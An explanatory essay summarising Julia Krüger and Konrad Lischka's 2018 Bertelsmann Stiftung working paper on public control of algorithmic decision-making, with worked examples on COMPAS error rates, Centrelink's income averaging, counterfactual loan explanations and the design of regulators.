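# Julia Krüger and Konrad Lischka's 2018 proposals for making algorithms serve people

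## What is the report, and what problem does it address?

In May 2018 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published a working paper by Julia Krüger and Konrad Lischka, *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* ("So that machines serve people"). The paper collects proposals for public control of software that helps decide which secondary school a child attends, where the police patrol or which defendants count as dangerous. An English edition, *Machines in the Service of Humankind*, followed that November.

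Krüger is an independent social scientist in Berlin who works on internet policy, data protection and machine learning. Lischka, a former journalist, was deputy head of the internet section at Spiegel Online and then a consultant to the state chancellery of North Rhine-Westphalia before he joined the foundation in April 2016. He led its "Ethics of Algorithms" project, which studied the social consequences of automated decisions and ran from 2017 to 2022, according to the foundation's catalogue entry for the English edition. He signed the German preface as project leader, with his colleague Ralph Müller-Eiselt. He left in July 2018, and Carla Hustedt signed the English preface in his place.

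The German subtitle has "algorithmic processes" where the English one has "AI". The German wording fits the contents better because several of the paper's main examples, including the software that allocated university places in France, do not learn from data.

Krüger and Lischka propose little of their own. They survey what computer scientists, lawyers, campaigners and government commissions had suggested by the spring of 2018, in 20 fact boxes. Each box gives a key idea, the people it concerns, the bodies that could put it into effect, the instruments they would need and the state of development. The state of development is some form of "idea" in 18 boxes, and simply "idea" in nine of those. The two exceptions are watchdog organisations, some of which already existed, and the search for gaps in current law, where Krüger and Lischka saw "initial approaches". An "idea" was not always untried,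 since the label also covers duties to inform the people affected, and EU law already imposed a version of those. The order of the boxes doesn't reliably show how developed the proposals were either. The German text describes it as vague to concrete and the English text as concrete to vague, although the order is the same in both.

### Software and the people around it

An algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system is software that produces a score, a forecast or a decision about a case. It includes the algorithm, the input and output data, a model, and an operationalisation, which translates a vague concept into something a computer can count. For example, a social network that wants to show its members the most relevant posts needs a way to measure relevance. Its developers might count comments and favourites, or measure how long people spend reading or how varied a crowd shares the post.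 A person has to choose which measure to use, and each reflects a quite different idea of relevance.

An ADM process is the software together with the staff, rules and organisation that use it. The process raises other questions, such as whether staff know how to read a forecast, whether they can overrule it without harming their careers, and whether anyone corrects errors when people complain. Krüger and Lischka give the example of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of involvement in crime. Its developers meant it for prevention, but the police used it to investigate crimes, a failure of the process that better software would not have fixed.

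Software also varies in how much of the final decision it makes. Precobs, a German program, provides decision support by forecasting where burglaries are likely, and a patrol can choose whether to change its route. A credit-rating system that grants or withholds payment by invoice without human review is automated decision-making. The distinction matters legally because the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU law that took effect in the same month as the German edition, gives people a general right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Krüger and Lischka read this right as not covering software that only advises.

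Advice from software can work much like a decision, however. Krüger and Lischka report that people who use such software rarely depart from its recommendation, and that a major reason is the time it takes to justify a different choice. They cite a study of Polish job centres, where software sorted the unemployed into categories with different support programmes, and an essay by the political adviser Philipp Otto. These two sources are limited evidence for such a general claim. If the claim holds, a law that covers only fully automated decisions misses most of the systems in use, so Krüger and Lischka want duties of disclosure and rights of objection to cover advisory software too.

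### Which systems deserve close review

Nobody could inspect every algorithm, and some, such as spell checkers, hardly need it. Krüger and Lischka argue that the more a system could affect social inclusion (*Teilhabe* in German), the more rigorously it should be reviewed. Social inclusion here means an equal part in political decisions and a fair chance to share in social, cultural and economic life, including housing, health care, education and work.

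Krüger and Lischka took this rule from an earlier study for the same foundation. In *Calculated participation*, Vieth and Wagner (2017) drew up seven criteria, each worth zero to two points, so a system can score at most 14.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The operator has few rivals or none | Only the state can grant a visa |
| Dependency | Leaving is costly | Platform workers may lose their job history and ratings |
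| Self-determination | People have little real say in the result | Moderators under time pressure can barely check the software's work |
| Adaptation | People change their behaviour to suit the system | Users adjust to the logic of Twitter's "trending topics" |
| Reach | The system touches many people | Many employers in one industry use the same selection software |
| System change | The principles of a field shift | Health insurance contributions come to depend on individual factors |
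| Discrimination | Some groups fare worse | Google showed better-paid job advertisements to users it classed as men |

Vieth and Wagner want to know how much a system could improve or worsen people's chances, so a high score does not mean that the system is bad. They think a large possible benefit also deserves a closer look. Much of their scheme depends on whether people can avoid the system. A driver who dislikes one insurer's quote can usually ask another, but someone the police have marked as a risk has no such alternative, so the police should explain their software more fully than the insurer should.

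Any criterion the assessor cannot evaluate scores zero, so an operator who keeps a system's workings secret could get a lower score, and a lighter review, than one who discloses them. Krüger and Lischka adopt the principle behind the scoring but not the points. They ask whether the system evaluates people, how much power the operator has, how much those people depend on the result, and how far the system reaches.

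### New York's school places

A program that allocates school places ranks high on each of these measures. New York City used one for its secondary schools. It matched pupils' preferences with the schools' admission criteria and the number of free places. In its first year, the number of pupils without a place fell from 31,000 to 3,000, according to a *New York Times* article by Tracy Tullis that Krüger and Lischka cite. The city's Independent Budget Office was pleased because many more pupils got into schools they had asked for.

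The same office had a doubt about the program, because pupils with below-average grades systematically went to schools with below-average ratings. The program was working correctly, since the pupils or their parents had listed these schools. But weak schools and pupils with weak grades are concentrated in the poorer parts of the city, while many of the better schools are near the homes of wealthier families. Distance influences which schools families list, and some schools made it their main criterion for admission. A program that follows all these preferences will largely reproduce the existing inequality between neighbourhoods.

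Krüger and Lischka say only that this is "presumably" what happened, and the figures they quote cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of where people live. Any procedure that followed the same preferences, even one using paper forms, might have had much the same result. That rather strengthens their point, because the city must first decide whether to satisfy as many individual wishes as possible or to loosen the tie between a child's background and schooling. Both goals are defensible, and the program can serve either once somebody has chosen. Checking that the code works cannot settle that choice. The city must also decide beforehand whether to provide more good schools, which a program for allocating places cannot do.

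Krüger and Lischka do not say which goal New York should have picked. They believe nobody can set socially useful goals for all systems in advance, and they want a political process for each new system, involving the people it will affect. They are much less clear about what should happen when those people continue to disagree.

None of this justifies handing every decision back to human officials, because people discriminate too. In a German study that Krüger and Lischka cite, applicants with a Turkish name had to send seven applications to get one interview, compared with five for applicants with a German name. Software applies the same criteria to every case, and its developers can exclude a criterion such as the applicant's name from the start. But they can also build in existing bias, for example by training a program to find applicants who resemble the most successful fifth of a firm's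 current staff. The program may then reproduce whatever prejudice shaped that group.

### Four fields of action

The first task is to examine a system's optimization goal, the measurable result its developers want it to achieve. Five of the 20 boxes deal with this.

A suitable goal can still come to grief in the execution. At Berlin's Südkreuz station the police tested software that compared camera footage with photographs of wanted people. Such a system should recognise as many wanted people as possible (high sensitivity) and leave everybody else alone (high specificity), but tuning it towards one of these aims costs something on the other. Krüger and Lischka do the sum for 160,000 passengers a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent:

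160,000 × 0.01 = 1,600 false alarms a day.

Even a rate of one in ten thousand would leave 16 false alarms. Since very few passengers are wanted, nearly everyone stopped would be the wrong person. How many such stops are acceptable is again a political question, so implementation can't be fully separated from the choice of goals. Eight boxes, the largest group, concern ways of checking how a system works in practice.

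Other risks become visible only across a whole sector. Once a program exists, applying it to more cases costs little, so a few programs can come to dominate a field. Machine learning strengthens this tendency, because the companies with the most users also collect the most data on how well their systems perform. If most employers in an industry relied on one selection program, a single mistake in it would affect an applicant at every firm that used it. Krüger and Lischka therefore consider a variety of systems, operators and goals valuable in itself, and devote four boxes to it.

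The last three boxes are about capable institutions and citizens, which the other work depends on. The example is again from New York, where city council member James Vacca complained that the police had never properly explained to him how they planned shifts in the Bronx precincts. Late in 2017 the council decided to set up a working group on the city's algorithms, and the lawyer Julia Powles promptly asked how it would manage without the cooperation of the agencies and their contractors. Krüger and Lischka conclude that a public body cannot review anything without both expertise and legal authority.

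### Platforms and "strong AI"

Krüger and Lischka acknowledge that companies use more ADM than governments do, but they use commercial platforms mainly as illustrations. Their survey includes border control software but leaves out consumer profiles, market segmentation and personalised recommendations. This limit keeps the paper manageable, but it is a little odd given that the paper uses a definition of social inclusion that begins with political participation, and that Krüger and Lischka worry about what search engines and social networks do to public debate. Vieth and Wagner had included newsfeeds among their cases.

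The report also excludes "strong AI" from its scope. Krüger and Lischka treated "weak AI" as a synonym for machine learning. They defined strong AI as a learning system that could solve problems other than those specified in advance, set its own optimization goals and choose its own training data. They called concerns about it "today unjustified" because people still set the goals, selected the data and supplied the basic models. Following a 2018 book by the journalist Thomas Ramge, they wrote that strong AI existed only in fiction and as an aim of some research projects.

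The passage is more an argument about responsibility than a forecast. If an agency can say that the machine decided by itself, nobody has to answer for the goal behind the decision. When a decision is hard to explain, Krüger and Lischka attribute the difficulty to partly automated learning and complexity, and they reject the machine's supposed autonomy as an excuse.

Both editions limit the judgement to the time of writing, with "today" in English and "derzeit" ("at present") in German. Later events therefore cannot refute it, but a reader in 2026 cannot assume that it still holds. The definition of "strong AI" combines abilities that could develop separately. For example, a system might solve problems that nobody had specified while people still chose its goals and training data. The label "strong AI" would be of little use in judging such a system, but the argument about responsibility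 would still apply, because people would have commissioned the system and put it to use.

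## How would people understand and check a single system?

If people are to answer for the goal behind a decision, someone has to write that goal down before the software runs. Krüger and Lischka illustrate this with software that assigns patients to beds on a hospital's wards. The job sounds routine, but the hospital could aim to fill as many beds as possible, to bill insurers for as much as possible, to give patients the best care or to protect its reputation. They want developers to record such goals in a "matrix of interests", next to the groups that each goal affects. They list the four goals without filling in the matrix, but one might begin like this:

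| Goal | Who gains most directly | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| High occupancy | Hospital management | Emergency patients, if no bed is free |
| High reimbursement | The hospital's budget | Insurers, and patients whose treatment pays badly |
| Quality of care | Patients | Management, if specialised beds stand empty |
| Reputation | The hospital as an institution | Patients with difficult cases, who may spoil its statistics |

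A matrix like this makes it harder for a hospital to present full occupancy as the only goal its developers could have chosen, and it shows whom to invite to the discussion. People would still have to decide how much an empty bed is worth. The matrix's weakness is that the developers or operators fill it in, and they may leave out a group through self-interest or ignorance. Krüger and Lischka ask how to prevent this and who would check the matrix's quality, but they answer neither question.

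The matrix could form part of an impact assessment, a document stating a system's goals, data and expected effects so that others can judge its use. The idea is modelled on environmental impact statements for construction projects. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wanted operators to produce such a document as the basis for an independent review. Once the system was running, anyone could compare its results with the operator's predictions. In Germany, Katharina Zweig of the Technical University of Kaiserslautern suggested a similar document called a *Beipackzettel*, after the leaflet in a packet of medicine. It would list a system's area of use, assumptions and social side effects. Krüger and Lischka would add expected error rates and a plan for checking quality in use, for example by comparing the training data with the data the system processes in practice.

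The lawyer Andrew Selbst proposed a version of impact assessments for police forecasting software that would compare several algorithms and models for the same task, for both effectiveness and discrimination. This is an improvement, since assessing one system alone gives the public little idea whether another would do better. The working paper leaves open whether the law should require impact assessments or operators should commit to them voluntarily. In a shorter chapter from the same year, *Was zu tun ist, damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen*, Krüger and Lischka put the word "mandatory" in the heading.

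### Participation and professional ethics

The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron compares developing such systems to lawmaking, because developers translate political aims into code. She wants the rules in software to be published and debated, as laws are. Her "information technology review boards" would let experts and the public follow a system from development to evaluation. Krüger and Lischka mention good experiences with participation in American social security, without giving details. They also take models from medicine, such as patients' representatives inside the organisations that develop the software, or local committees of patients, doctors, hospitals and data scientists.

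These proposals don't fully address the difficulty of involving large numbers of people. A few patients can sit on a committee about hospital beds, but a program that assigns school places affects families across a whole city. Krüger and Lischka acknowledge this and ask who could explain the technical details to so many people.

Developers also need to know what they owe the people their systems affect. Some codes of ethics prescribe outcomes. A draft by the engineers' association IEEE, for instance, told its readers to "prioritize the maximum benefit to humanity and the natural environment". Few would disagree with that principle, but it is hard to apply to a decision about hospital beds. Krüger and Lischka prefer a code that governs procedure because developers, unlike doctors or journalists, neither set the goals of their work alone nor see all its consequences. Under such a code, developers'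 duty is to make public scrutiny possible.

Krüger and Lischka's favorite example is a set of principles from FAT/ML, a network of researchers on fairness and accountability in machine learning. FAT/ML asks developers to provide a route for complaints, explain decisions in plain language, record sources of error, let outsiders test the system, and avoid unfair differences between demographic groups. The last principle is about outcomes, and people who accept it can still disagree about what it requires, as the dispute over American court software showed.

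Krüger and Lischka also found no proposal that explained how to make a code of professional ethics binding on everyone who works on a system. Medical students have to take ethics courses, and German journalists have a press council that reviews cases. But data scientists had no standard training in 2018, and many came from the natural sciences.

### What data protection law required

People assessed by software need more than a public document about the system. In 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gave people some rights against operators. Articles 13 to 15 required operators to provide meaningful information about the logic, significance and intended effects of an automated decision, at least where the decision had legal or similarly serious consequences. People could also ask for a copy of their data and demand that operators correct errors.

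The English edition misleadingly reads as if Article 22 dealt with partly automated systems. In the German text (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2018), Articles 13 to 15 apply "in conjunction with" Article 22, and the duties concern automated decisions.

Like the right not to be subject to automated decisions, these duties do not cover software that only advises. A job centre, for example, would not have to tell an unemployed person how its software categorised her. Krüger and Lischka point to New York City, which treated decisions and recommendations alike when it regulated its own systems. They also object that the duties do not cover software that shapes what people see, such as software that ranks posts on a social network.

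In the shorter chapter, Krüger and Lischka say that the regulation's exceptions and restrictions make its effectiveness uncertain even for fully automated decisions, though they do not go through these limits individually. Some systems also change too fast for a description to stay accurate. Google's search algorithm, for example, used more than 200 variables, and the company changed it hundreds of times a year.

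People also have to know about a system before they can ask about it. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, had proposed a "data letter" to deal with this. Companies and public bodies would regularly send people the data they held on them, including profiles and assumptions about their preferences.

### The loan that needed a higher income

Someone who is refused a loan may care more about what would have got her the money than about how the software works. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute therefore proposed counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. Krüger and Lischka give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant what yearly income she would have needed.

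Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the bank's software gives one point for every €1,000 of income, deducts two points for every €1,000 of debt and three for an address in certain postcodes, and approves loans from 20 points. An applicant earns €33,000, owes €6,000 and lives in one of those postcodes:

33 − 12 − 3 = 18 points.

Suppose a bank rejects a woman's loan application. She would have got the loan if her income had been €2,000 higher, or if her debt had been €1,000 lower. Both statements are counterfactual explanations, and the more helpful one describes the change she can make more easily. The bank can give her either explanation without publishing its formula or anyone else's data. This is much of the method's appeal, since trade secrets, privacy and the risk of manipulation are often obstacles to fuller disclosure.

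But neither statement mentions the postcode, and without that deduction she would have had 21 points and the loan. If the bank's record is wrong and she owes only €3,000, she already qualifies, and the advice to pay off €1,000 is mistaken. Krüger and Lischka object more generally that an explanation of this kind may not reveal poor data, the over- or underrepresentation of certain groups, or faults in the system's design. They add that software would generate the explanations, so somebody would have to check whether its code is open to inspection and how reliable it is when the system it explains works with probabilities.

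Krüger and Lischka still consider the idea promising, and it probably is for a person who wants to change a single decision. But someone has to look at many decisions together to find a penalty on certain postcodes.

### Which errors count

An algorithm audit does this, but the auditor first has to know which errors matter. The face-recognition test at Berlin's Südkreuz station, for example, had 1,600 false alarms a day. If ten wanted people were among the passengers and the software recognised nine, the police would stop about 1,609 people to find those nine. If the operator required a closer match before each alarm, the false alarms might fall to 16, but the software might recognise only five of the ten. The numbers of wanted people are made up, but Krüger and Lischka describe the same trade-off. The software can work as designed at either setting. An audit can measure how many suspects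 the police would miss and how many innocent people they would stop, but it can't determine whether finding four more suspects is worth stopping nearly 1,600 more people.

American courts use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. It had been in use for years before any outsider examined its errors systematically. In May 2016, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that compared the program's forecasts with what happened to some 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants had been rated low risk, compared with 28 percent of black defendants.

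The vendor, Northpointe, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant. It argued that a given risk rating was about equally likely to be right for black and white defendants. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that things look very different to defendants whom the program has wrongly marked as future criminals.

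Both sides can be right about the numbers. Imagine a program that rates two groups of 100 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, people who reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

A high-risk rating means the same in both groups, as the vendor demands, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one. When groups have different reoffending rates and the forecasts are imperfect, a developer generally cannot equalise both the meaning of the ratings and the rates of both kinds of error. The recorded reoffending rates are also open to dispute, because they depend partly on whom the police arrest. A developer therefore cannot follow the instruction to "avoid unfair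 differences" until someone decides which difference is unfair, which is again a decision about goals.

ProPublica's finding holds despite a flaw in its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had assembled their main data set incorrectly, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. Correcting the mistake had little effect on the error rates at the centre of the story. It had more effect on the share of risk ratings that proved right, the kind of figure the vendor relied on.

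COMPAS can also be judged on how well it predicted reoffending, regardless of the defendant's race. The vendor put its quality at 70 percent, and Krafft and Zweig (2018), in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann*, got the same result from ProPublica's data. This figure is the share of pairs, each made up of one person who reoffended and one who did not, in which the program gave the higher score to the person who reoffended.

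Krafft and Zweig show how little this can mean with an example of 100 people, ten of whom reoffend. Pairing each person who reoffends with each who doesn't gives 10 × 90 = 900 pairs. In their example, 630 of these, or 70 percent, are in the right order, although only two of the ten people with the highest scores reoffend. The measure suits an employer choosing between two candidates, but a judge must decide whether one defendant is dangerous. In the real data, about half of the people in the high-risk class reoffended, and for serious crimes such as robbery only 20 percent did. Even these figures may overstate the program's accuracy if the data Krafft and Zweig used contained the mistake found in 2019.

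### Testing a system from outside

Krafft and Zweig could do all this without seeing the program's code, using only the scores and a record of what the defendants did later. This method, called input-output analysis, compares what goes into a system with what comes out. Krüger and Lischka think reviewers can examine the individual components of a fairly simple system such as COMPAS if the operator discloses them. For complex systems whose parts constantly interact, they see input-output analysis as the starting point.

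A system is harder to check when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can find out whether a defendant reoffended, but they have no correct list of search results for a politician's name. They can still compare the lists that different people receive. Before the German federal election of 2017, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that the Bertelsmann Stiftung helped to fund, studied how far Google tailored its results to the individual. Through *Spiegel Online*, daily newspapers and social media, it asked people to install a browser extension that sent in their results for the names of 16 leading politicians and parties. Up to 600 people a day took part. The results showed little sign of strong personalisation, though they varied somewhat by region, for instance with links to local party branches.

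The researchers acknowledged that their sample of volunteers was not representative. People who answer an appeal in a news outlet may resemble one another, which would make similar results less surprising. The project also could not show how Google treated searches on other subjects. It is decent evidence against the idea that every voter saw different Google results, but it shows little else. Krüger and Lischka call the project innovative, but they also conclude that collecting data in this roundabout way is slow and patchy, so operators in certain fields should have to give researchers standardised access.

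### Secrets, terms of use and criminal law

Without such a duty, researchers depend on the operator's goodwill. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and whether a defendant had a job, but it withheld the calculations, which it called proprietary. Krüger and Lischka found that social networks were no more open. The only study of "echo chambers" with direct access to the relevant user data came from Facebook's own employees, and it covered just 2 percent of users, all of them heavy users who had stated their political views on the site.

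Researchers can study a system without the company's permission by collecting web pages automatically or opening several accounts under invented identities. An account that appears to belong to a black user, for example, can help test whether face-recognition software works equally well for everyone. These methods usually breach the company's terms of use. Krüger and Lischka report that in the United States such a breach could also count as unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, until a federal appeals court ruled in January 2018 that breaking a website's terms was not a crime. The German parliament was at the time considering a new offence of "digital trespass" that could have criminalised the same kind of research. American copyright law was another obstacle because it restricts bypassing technical locks even when nobody copies a protected work.

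Krüger and Lischka propose research exceptions in civil, copyright and computer-security law. For trade secrets, they want exceptions decided case by case and weighed against the operator's legitimate interests. Operators would also have to document their models, algorithms and data for the public or for regulators.

Some secrecy is justified, though. Krafft and Zweig recount that after Google published its PageRank method for ranking websites in 1998, site owners built networks of pages that linked to one another, hid popular search terms on their pages and bought links from reputable sites. For cases like this, Krüger and Lischka suggest qualified transparency, in which reviewers see everything but must keep it confidential, much as financial auditors do. The public then has to trust the reviewers, so it matters a great deal who appoints them. Another option is to make proof part of the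 procedure. The United States awards some visas by lottery and keeps both the applicants' data and the algorithm secret, but encryption and suitable tests could show that the draw was random.

Access to the algorithm has limited use if nobody knows where the data came from. The German government could not say which data the operator at Südkreuz had used to train the face-recognition software. Accurate data can also mislead. Krüger and Lischka imagine a company that studies its successful employees from the 1970s to the 1990s. Most were men who had done military service, and none held a certificate in Scrum, a modern method of running projects. A program trained on these records might favour former soldiers and ignore the certificate. The right to correct one's own data would not help, because every record is true.

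Krüger and Lischka want data sets to carry labels stating their origin, known biases and limits of use, so that people can trace training data as they can trace an egg to a farm. A research team had already tried such "datasheets" on a few real data sets. They also raise the possibility of a rule limiting software to settings like the one it was trained in. A hospital could then use a diagnostic program only for patients known to resemble those in the training data in the respects that matter for the diagnosis.

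## Who would supervise, and why does the report want many different systems?

Finding that a bank penalises certain postcodes helps only if somebody can make it stop. The person affected can try first, using Articles 21 and 22 of the GDPR, which let people object to the processing of their data, ask for a human to review an automated decision and put their own side of the case. Krüger and Lischka want operators to keep records that would let an outsider later reconstruct how a decision was made, which they call "decision forensics". Without such records, the reviewer may have little to go on except the score he is supposed to question.

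### Why single victims rarely sue

Few people take such a decision to court. Krüger and Lischka follow the legal scholar Gerald Spindler, who told the German parliament in 2015 that individuals had too little incentive and information to enforce data protection law, and that damages were hard to calculate. A woman rejected for a job by a firm's software sees only her own result. She may not suspect the software if she believes automated decisions are objective and so cannot discriminate, a belief that AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmenbasierte Diskriminierung* (2022) calls a widespread fallacy. Trials are also slow, and the legal scholar Mario Martini pointed out that a judgment two years after the event may concern software that has since changed.

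Even a successful lawsuit may help only the person who sued. Krüger and Lischka write that a New York court barred the use of software for evaluating teachers because its results were "arbitrary and capricious". According to the headline of the *New York Times* article they cite, the ruling was narrower, and the court vacated one Long Island teacher's evaluation.

They therefore suggest an association's right to sue (*Verbandsklagerecht*), which lets an organisation go to court over a breach that affects others. The English edition calls this a "class-action right", but in an American class action a member of the injured group sues on behalf of the rest, usually for damages, whereas a German association need not have been harmed itself. Consumer groups already had such a right in data protection, and Krüger and Lischka considered it a strong tool there. Anti-discrimination associations and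 the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency had no such right.

In 2016 an independent panel evaluating Germany's General Equal Treatment Act proposed two ways for the agency to go to court. If no particular victim was known, the agency could ask a court to establish a breach, and individuals could use the judgment as evidence in later suits. If there were known victims, the agency could, with their consent, ask the court to declare a practice unlawful without claiming anything on their behalf.

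Either version would spare the rejected applicant much of the cost and trouble of proving a pattern. But an association can only enforce existing law, and Martini found gaps in the Act. Outside employment, it covered contracts between private parties only if they were for insurance or with businesses that serve anyone, such as hotels and supermarkets. He suggested extending it to unequal treatment resulting from algorithmic data analysis. A chapter in *(Un)berechenbar*, a collection from Öffentliche IT, a German research centre on public-sector technology, proposes specialised arbitration bodies as well as wider rights for associations.

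It is unclear whether such suits would save the data protection authorities work. Spindler expected that they would, while another legal scholar, Alexander Roßnagel, expected them to create considerably more work for the authorities. Krüger and Lischka cite both men in support of the proposal without commenting on their disagreement.

### Centrelink's false debts

Organisations can achieve a good deal before anyone goes to court or sees any code. Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, used software to find people who had been overpaid unemployment benefit or social assistance and automatically send them demands for repayment. Krüger and Lischka say the software was wrong in at least 20,000 cases, and that people fought for months to have the errors corrected. Groups representing those affected collected individual cases and took them to the media, which started a public debate about how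 the system worked.

The main fault was simple enough to find in this way. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and then claimed benefits for the other half while he had no work. Averaging gives

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight,

so he appears to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while he was claiming benefits as a man without income. A few payslips set beside a few letters are enough to reveal the mistake. In July 2023 an Australian royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. The software had done what its designers intended, so a check for programming errors might have found nothing wrong.

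Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will examine it, either. OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, contained a serious security flaw, "Heartbleed", for years even though anyone could read the code. After the flaw was discovered in 2014, the foundation behind OpenSSL disclosed that essentially one full-time employee maintained the software. The Linux Foundation and large internet companies then began to pay for developers and audits. Krüger and Lischka conclude that watchdog groups need money and staff for the technical work, finding cases, suing for data and maintaining test databases. They would like some of these groups to take complaints directly from the public, as environmental organisations do.

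Watchdogs in turn depend on people who notice problems and report them. Krüger and Lischka found that nobody had measured what the German public knew about such software. Schools could teach the basics, but most people have left school, so adult education centres, consumer organisations and others would have to reach them.

A program called Justice.exe, written by students at the University of Utah, gives an idea of what they might teach. The user plays a judge who reads short descriptions of fictional defendants and gives each either the minimum or the maximum sentence. After 50 cases, the program shows which characteristics it has learned to associate with the maximum sentence, such as a criminal record, age or skin colour. In five minutes, the user sees how a machine learns a person's habits, including bad ones. The lawyers Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale suggested a more practical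 tool, a simulator in which borrowers could test how an overdue bill would affect their credit score. Krüger and Lischka approve of both but insist that people who never acquire such skills must also be able to defend themselves, with help from an institution if necessary.

### One agency or many regulators

That institution could be a new state agency for algorithmic systems. Krüger and Lischka would give it these tasks:

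- follow technical developments and the fields in which people apply them;
- assess risks that cross the boundaries between sectors;
- classify systems, for example by how they work, their complexity, area of use and risk;
- identify systems that call for state audits, certification or a ban;
- supervise the proper use of data;
- develop standards for security, research and use;
- regulate liability and review procedures.

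The people whose ideas they collected disagreed about how much power such a body should have. Most, including the American law professor Ryan Calo, wanted it to advise parliaments, governments and courts. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a more powerful agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies may sell them. The agency would set standards, require disclosure and, for certain complex and dangerous algorithms, demand proof of safety and effectiveness before sale. It could also attach conditions to its approval, such as allowing a self-driving system only on highways.

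Tutt gives examples of the standards he has in mind. One would require a self-driving car to have, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, based on the risk of driving in 2012. This is harder to prove than it may sound. By a common rule of thumb in statistics, a tester who has seen no accidents in a given distance can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below three per that distance. Even a car that never killed anyone would therefore need

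3 ÷ 1.13 × 100 million ≈ 265 million miles

of test driving. For rare harms, then, a regulator will often have to rely on simulations or keep checking after the product is in use. Another of his standards says that software for screening job applicants must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20 percent. That is much easier to test, but it settles by regulation which differences count as unfair.

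He argues for a central agency because the same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft. Separate regulators could treat it inconsistently, and each would have to learn what the others already knew. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a co-founder of AlgorithmWatch, argued instead that existing supervisors are much better placed to judge the context in which software operates. In Germany these include BaFin for financial markets, the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, and the technical inspection associations (TÜV) for cars. The law might need adjusting to let them do this.

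Both arguments have some force, but they suit different cases. Tutt's is strongest for general-purpose technology that moves between sectors, whereas many of the systems in the working paper serve one authority for one purpose. His way of choosing what to regulate also suits those systems poorly. He sketches a scale that begins with "white box" algorithms, which only follow predetermined instructions, and he would leave the vast majority of predictable algorithms alone. Centrelink's averaging was extremely predictable, so an agency that looked mainly for opacity and complexity would probably have let it through. That is a good reason to also classify systems by their effect on people, as Krüger and Lischka do.

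Krüger and Lischka try to combine the two approaches. The central agency would handle the overarching tasks, while existing authorities would build their own expertise, because nobody can review software used in pharmacology without knowing what drugs do. For a program that recommends doses, the agency might set the rules for documenting training data, and the drug institute might decide which errors are dangerous. This seems sensible, although both bodies would compete for specialists with companies that offer better pay and careers.

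Krüger and Lischka leave the division of power vague. In the main chapter, the agency identifies systems that need regulation, but they do not say who would then impose it. Their summary gives the agency "advisory, certification and approval functions", which is close to Tutt's position. Elsewhere they leave open whether oversight should come from an approval authority, an inspection body like the TÜV or a rating agency. The choice matters because an approval authority can keep a program off the market, while a rating agency can only give it a bad grade. They also do not say whose decision would stand if the central agency and BaFin disagreed about a credit-scoring program.

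Approval powers also carry risks. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, warns that oversight modelled on the FDA could lead to "check-box certification", distract from enforcing existing law and help companies gain influence over their regulator. The last risk also applies to the working paper's proposals, since Krüger and Lischka want the state to develop its controls with the operators.

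### What to forbid, and how fast

Some uses might be unacceptable no matter who supervises them. Krüger and Lischka report that several experts wanted to ban machine learning in courts, health care, education and social security if nobody could check and understand its individual results to a minimum standard. Security risks might justify other bans, for example if a system is not robust enough for its field of use.

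One reason Krüger and Lischka give for banning an algorithmic process is that it would undo the sharing of risk that society chose through social insurance. Under such a scheme, healthy people pay for the sick, partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If software could predict each member's costs, an insurer could use it to charge likely patients more, even if the predictions were accurate and free of bias. A better audit would not resolve this objection, because more accurate predictions would make the problem worse.

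Krüger and Lischka would allow exemptions from bans where necessary. A ban that an authority can lift works much like a requirement for approval, and someone would have to decide when a system had become understandable enough. So the bans also depend on the undecided question of what powers the agency would have.

Krüger and Lischka nevertheless warn against "over-hasty regulation" in a closing section headed "Act now!". They want an immediate survey, sector by sector, of where Germany uses algorithmic systems, who already supervises them, whether supervision happens before, during or after use, and where the gaps are. They also recommend testing several approaches in parallel. The caution is reasonable given how little anyone knew in 2018 about which systems were in use, but people would remain subject to the existing systems during the survey, and the paper sets no deadline for it.

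### Why one good system may not be enough

A regulator that looks at one system at a time could approve a hiring program and still miss the harm done when every employer uses it. Suppose ten firms use software that wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten. If all ten use the same program, anyone it misjudges gets ten refusals. If they use ten programs whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is

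0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

In both cases, a suitable person who applies to all ten firms is wrongly refused once on average. But with a single program, all the wrong refusals go to a tenth of these applicants, who are turned down by every firm.

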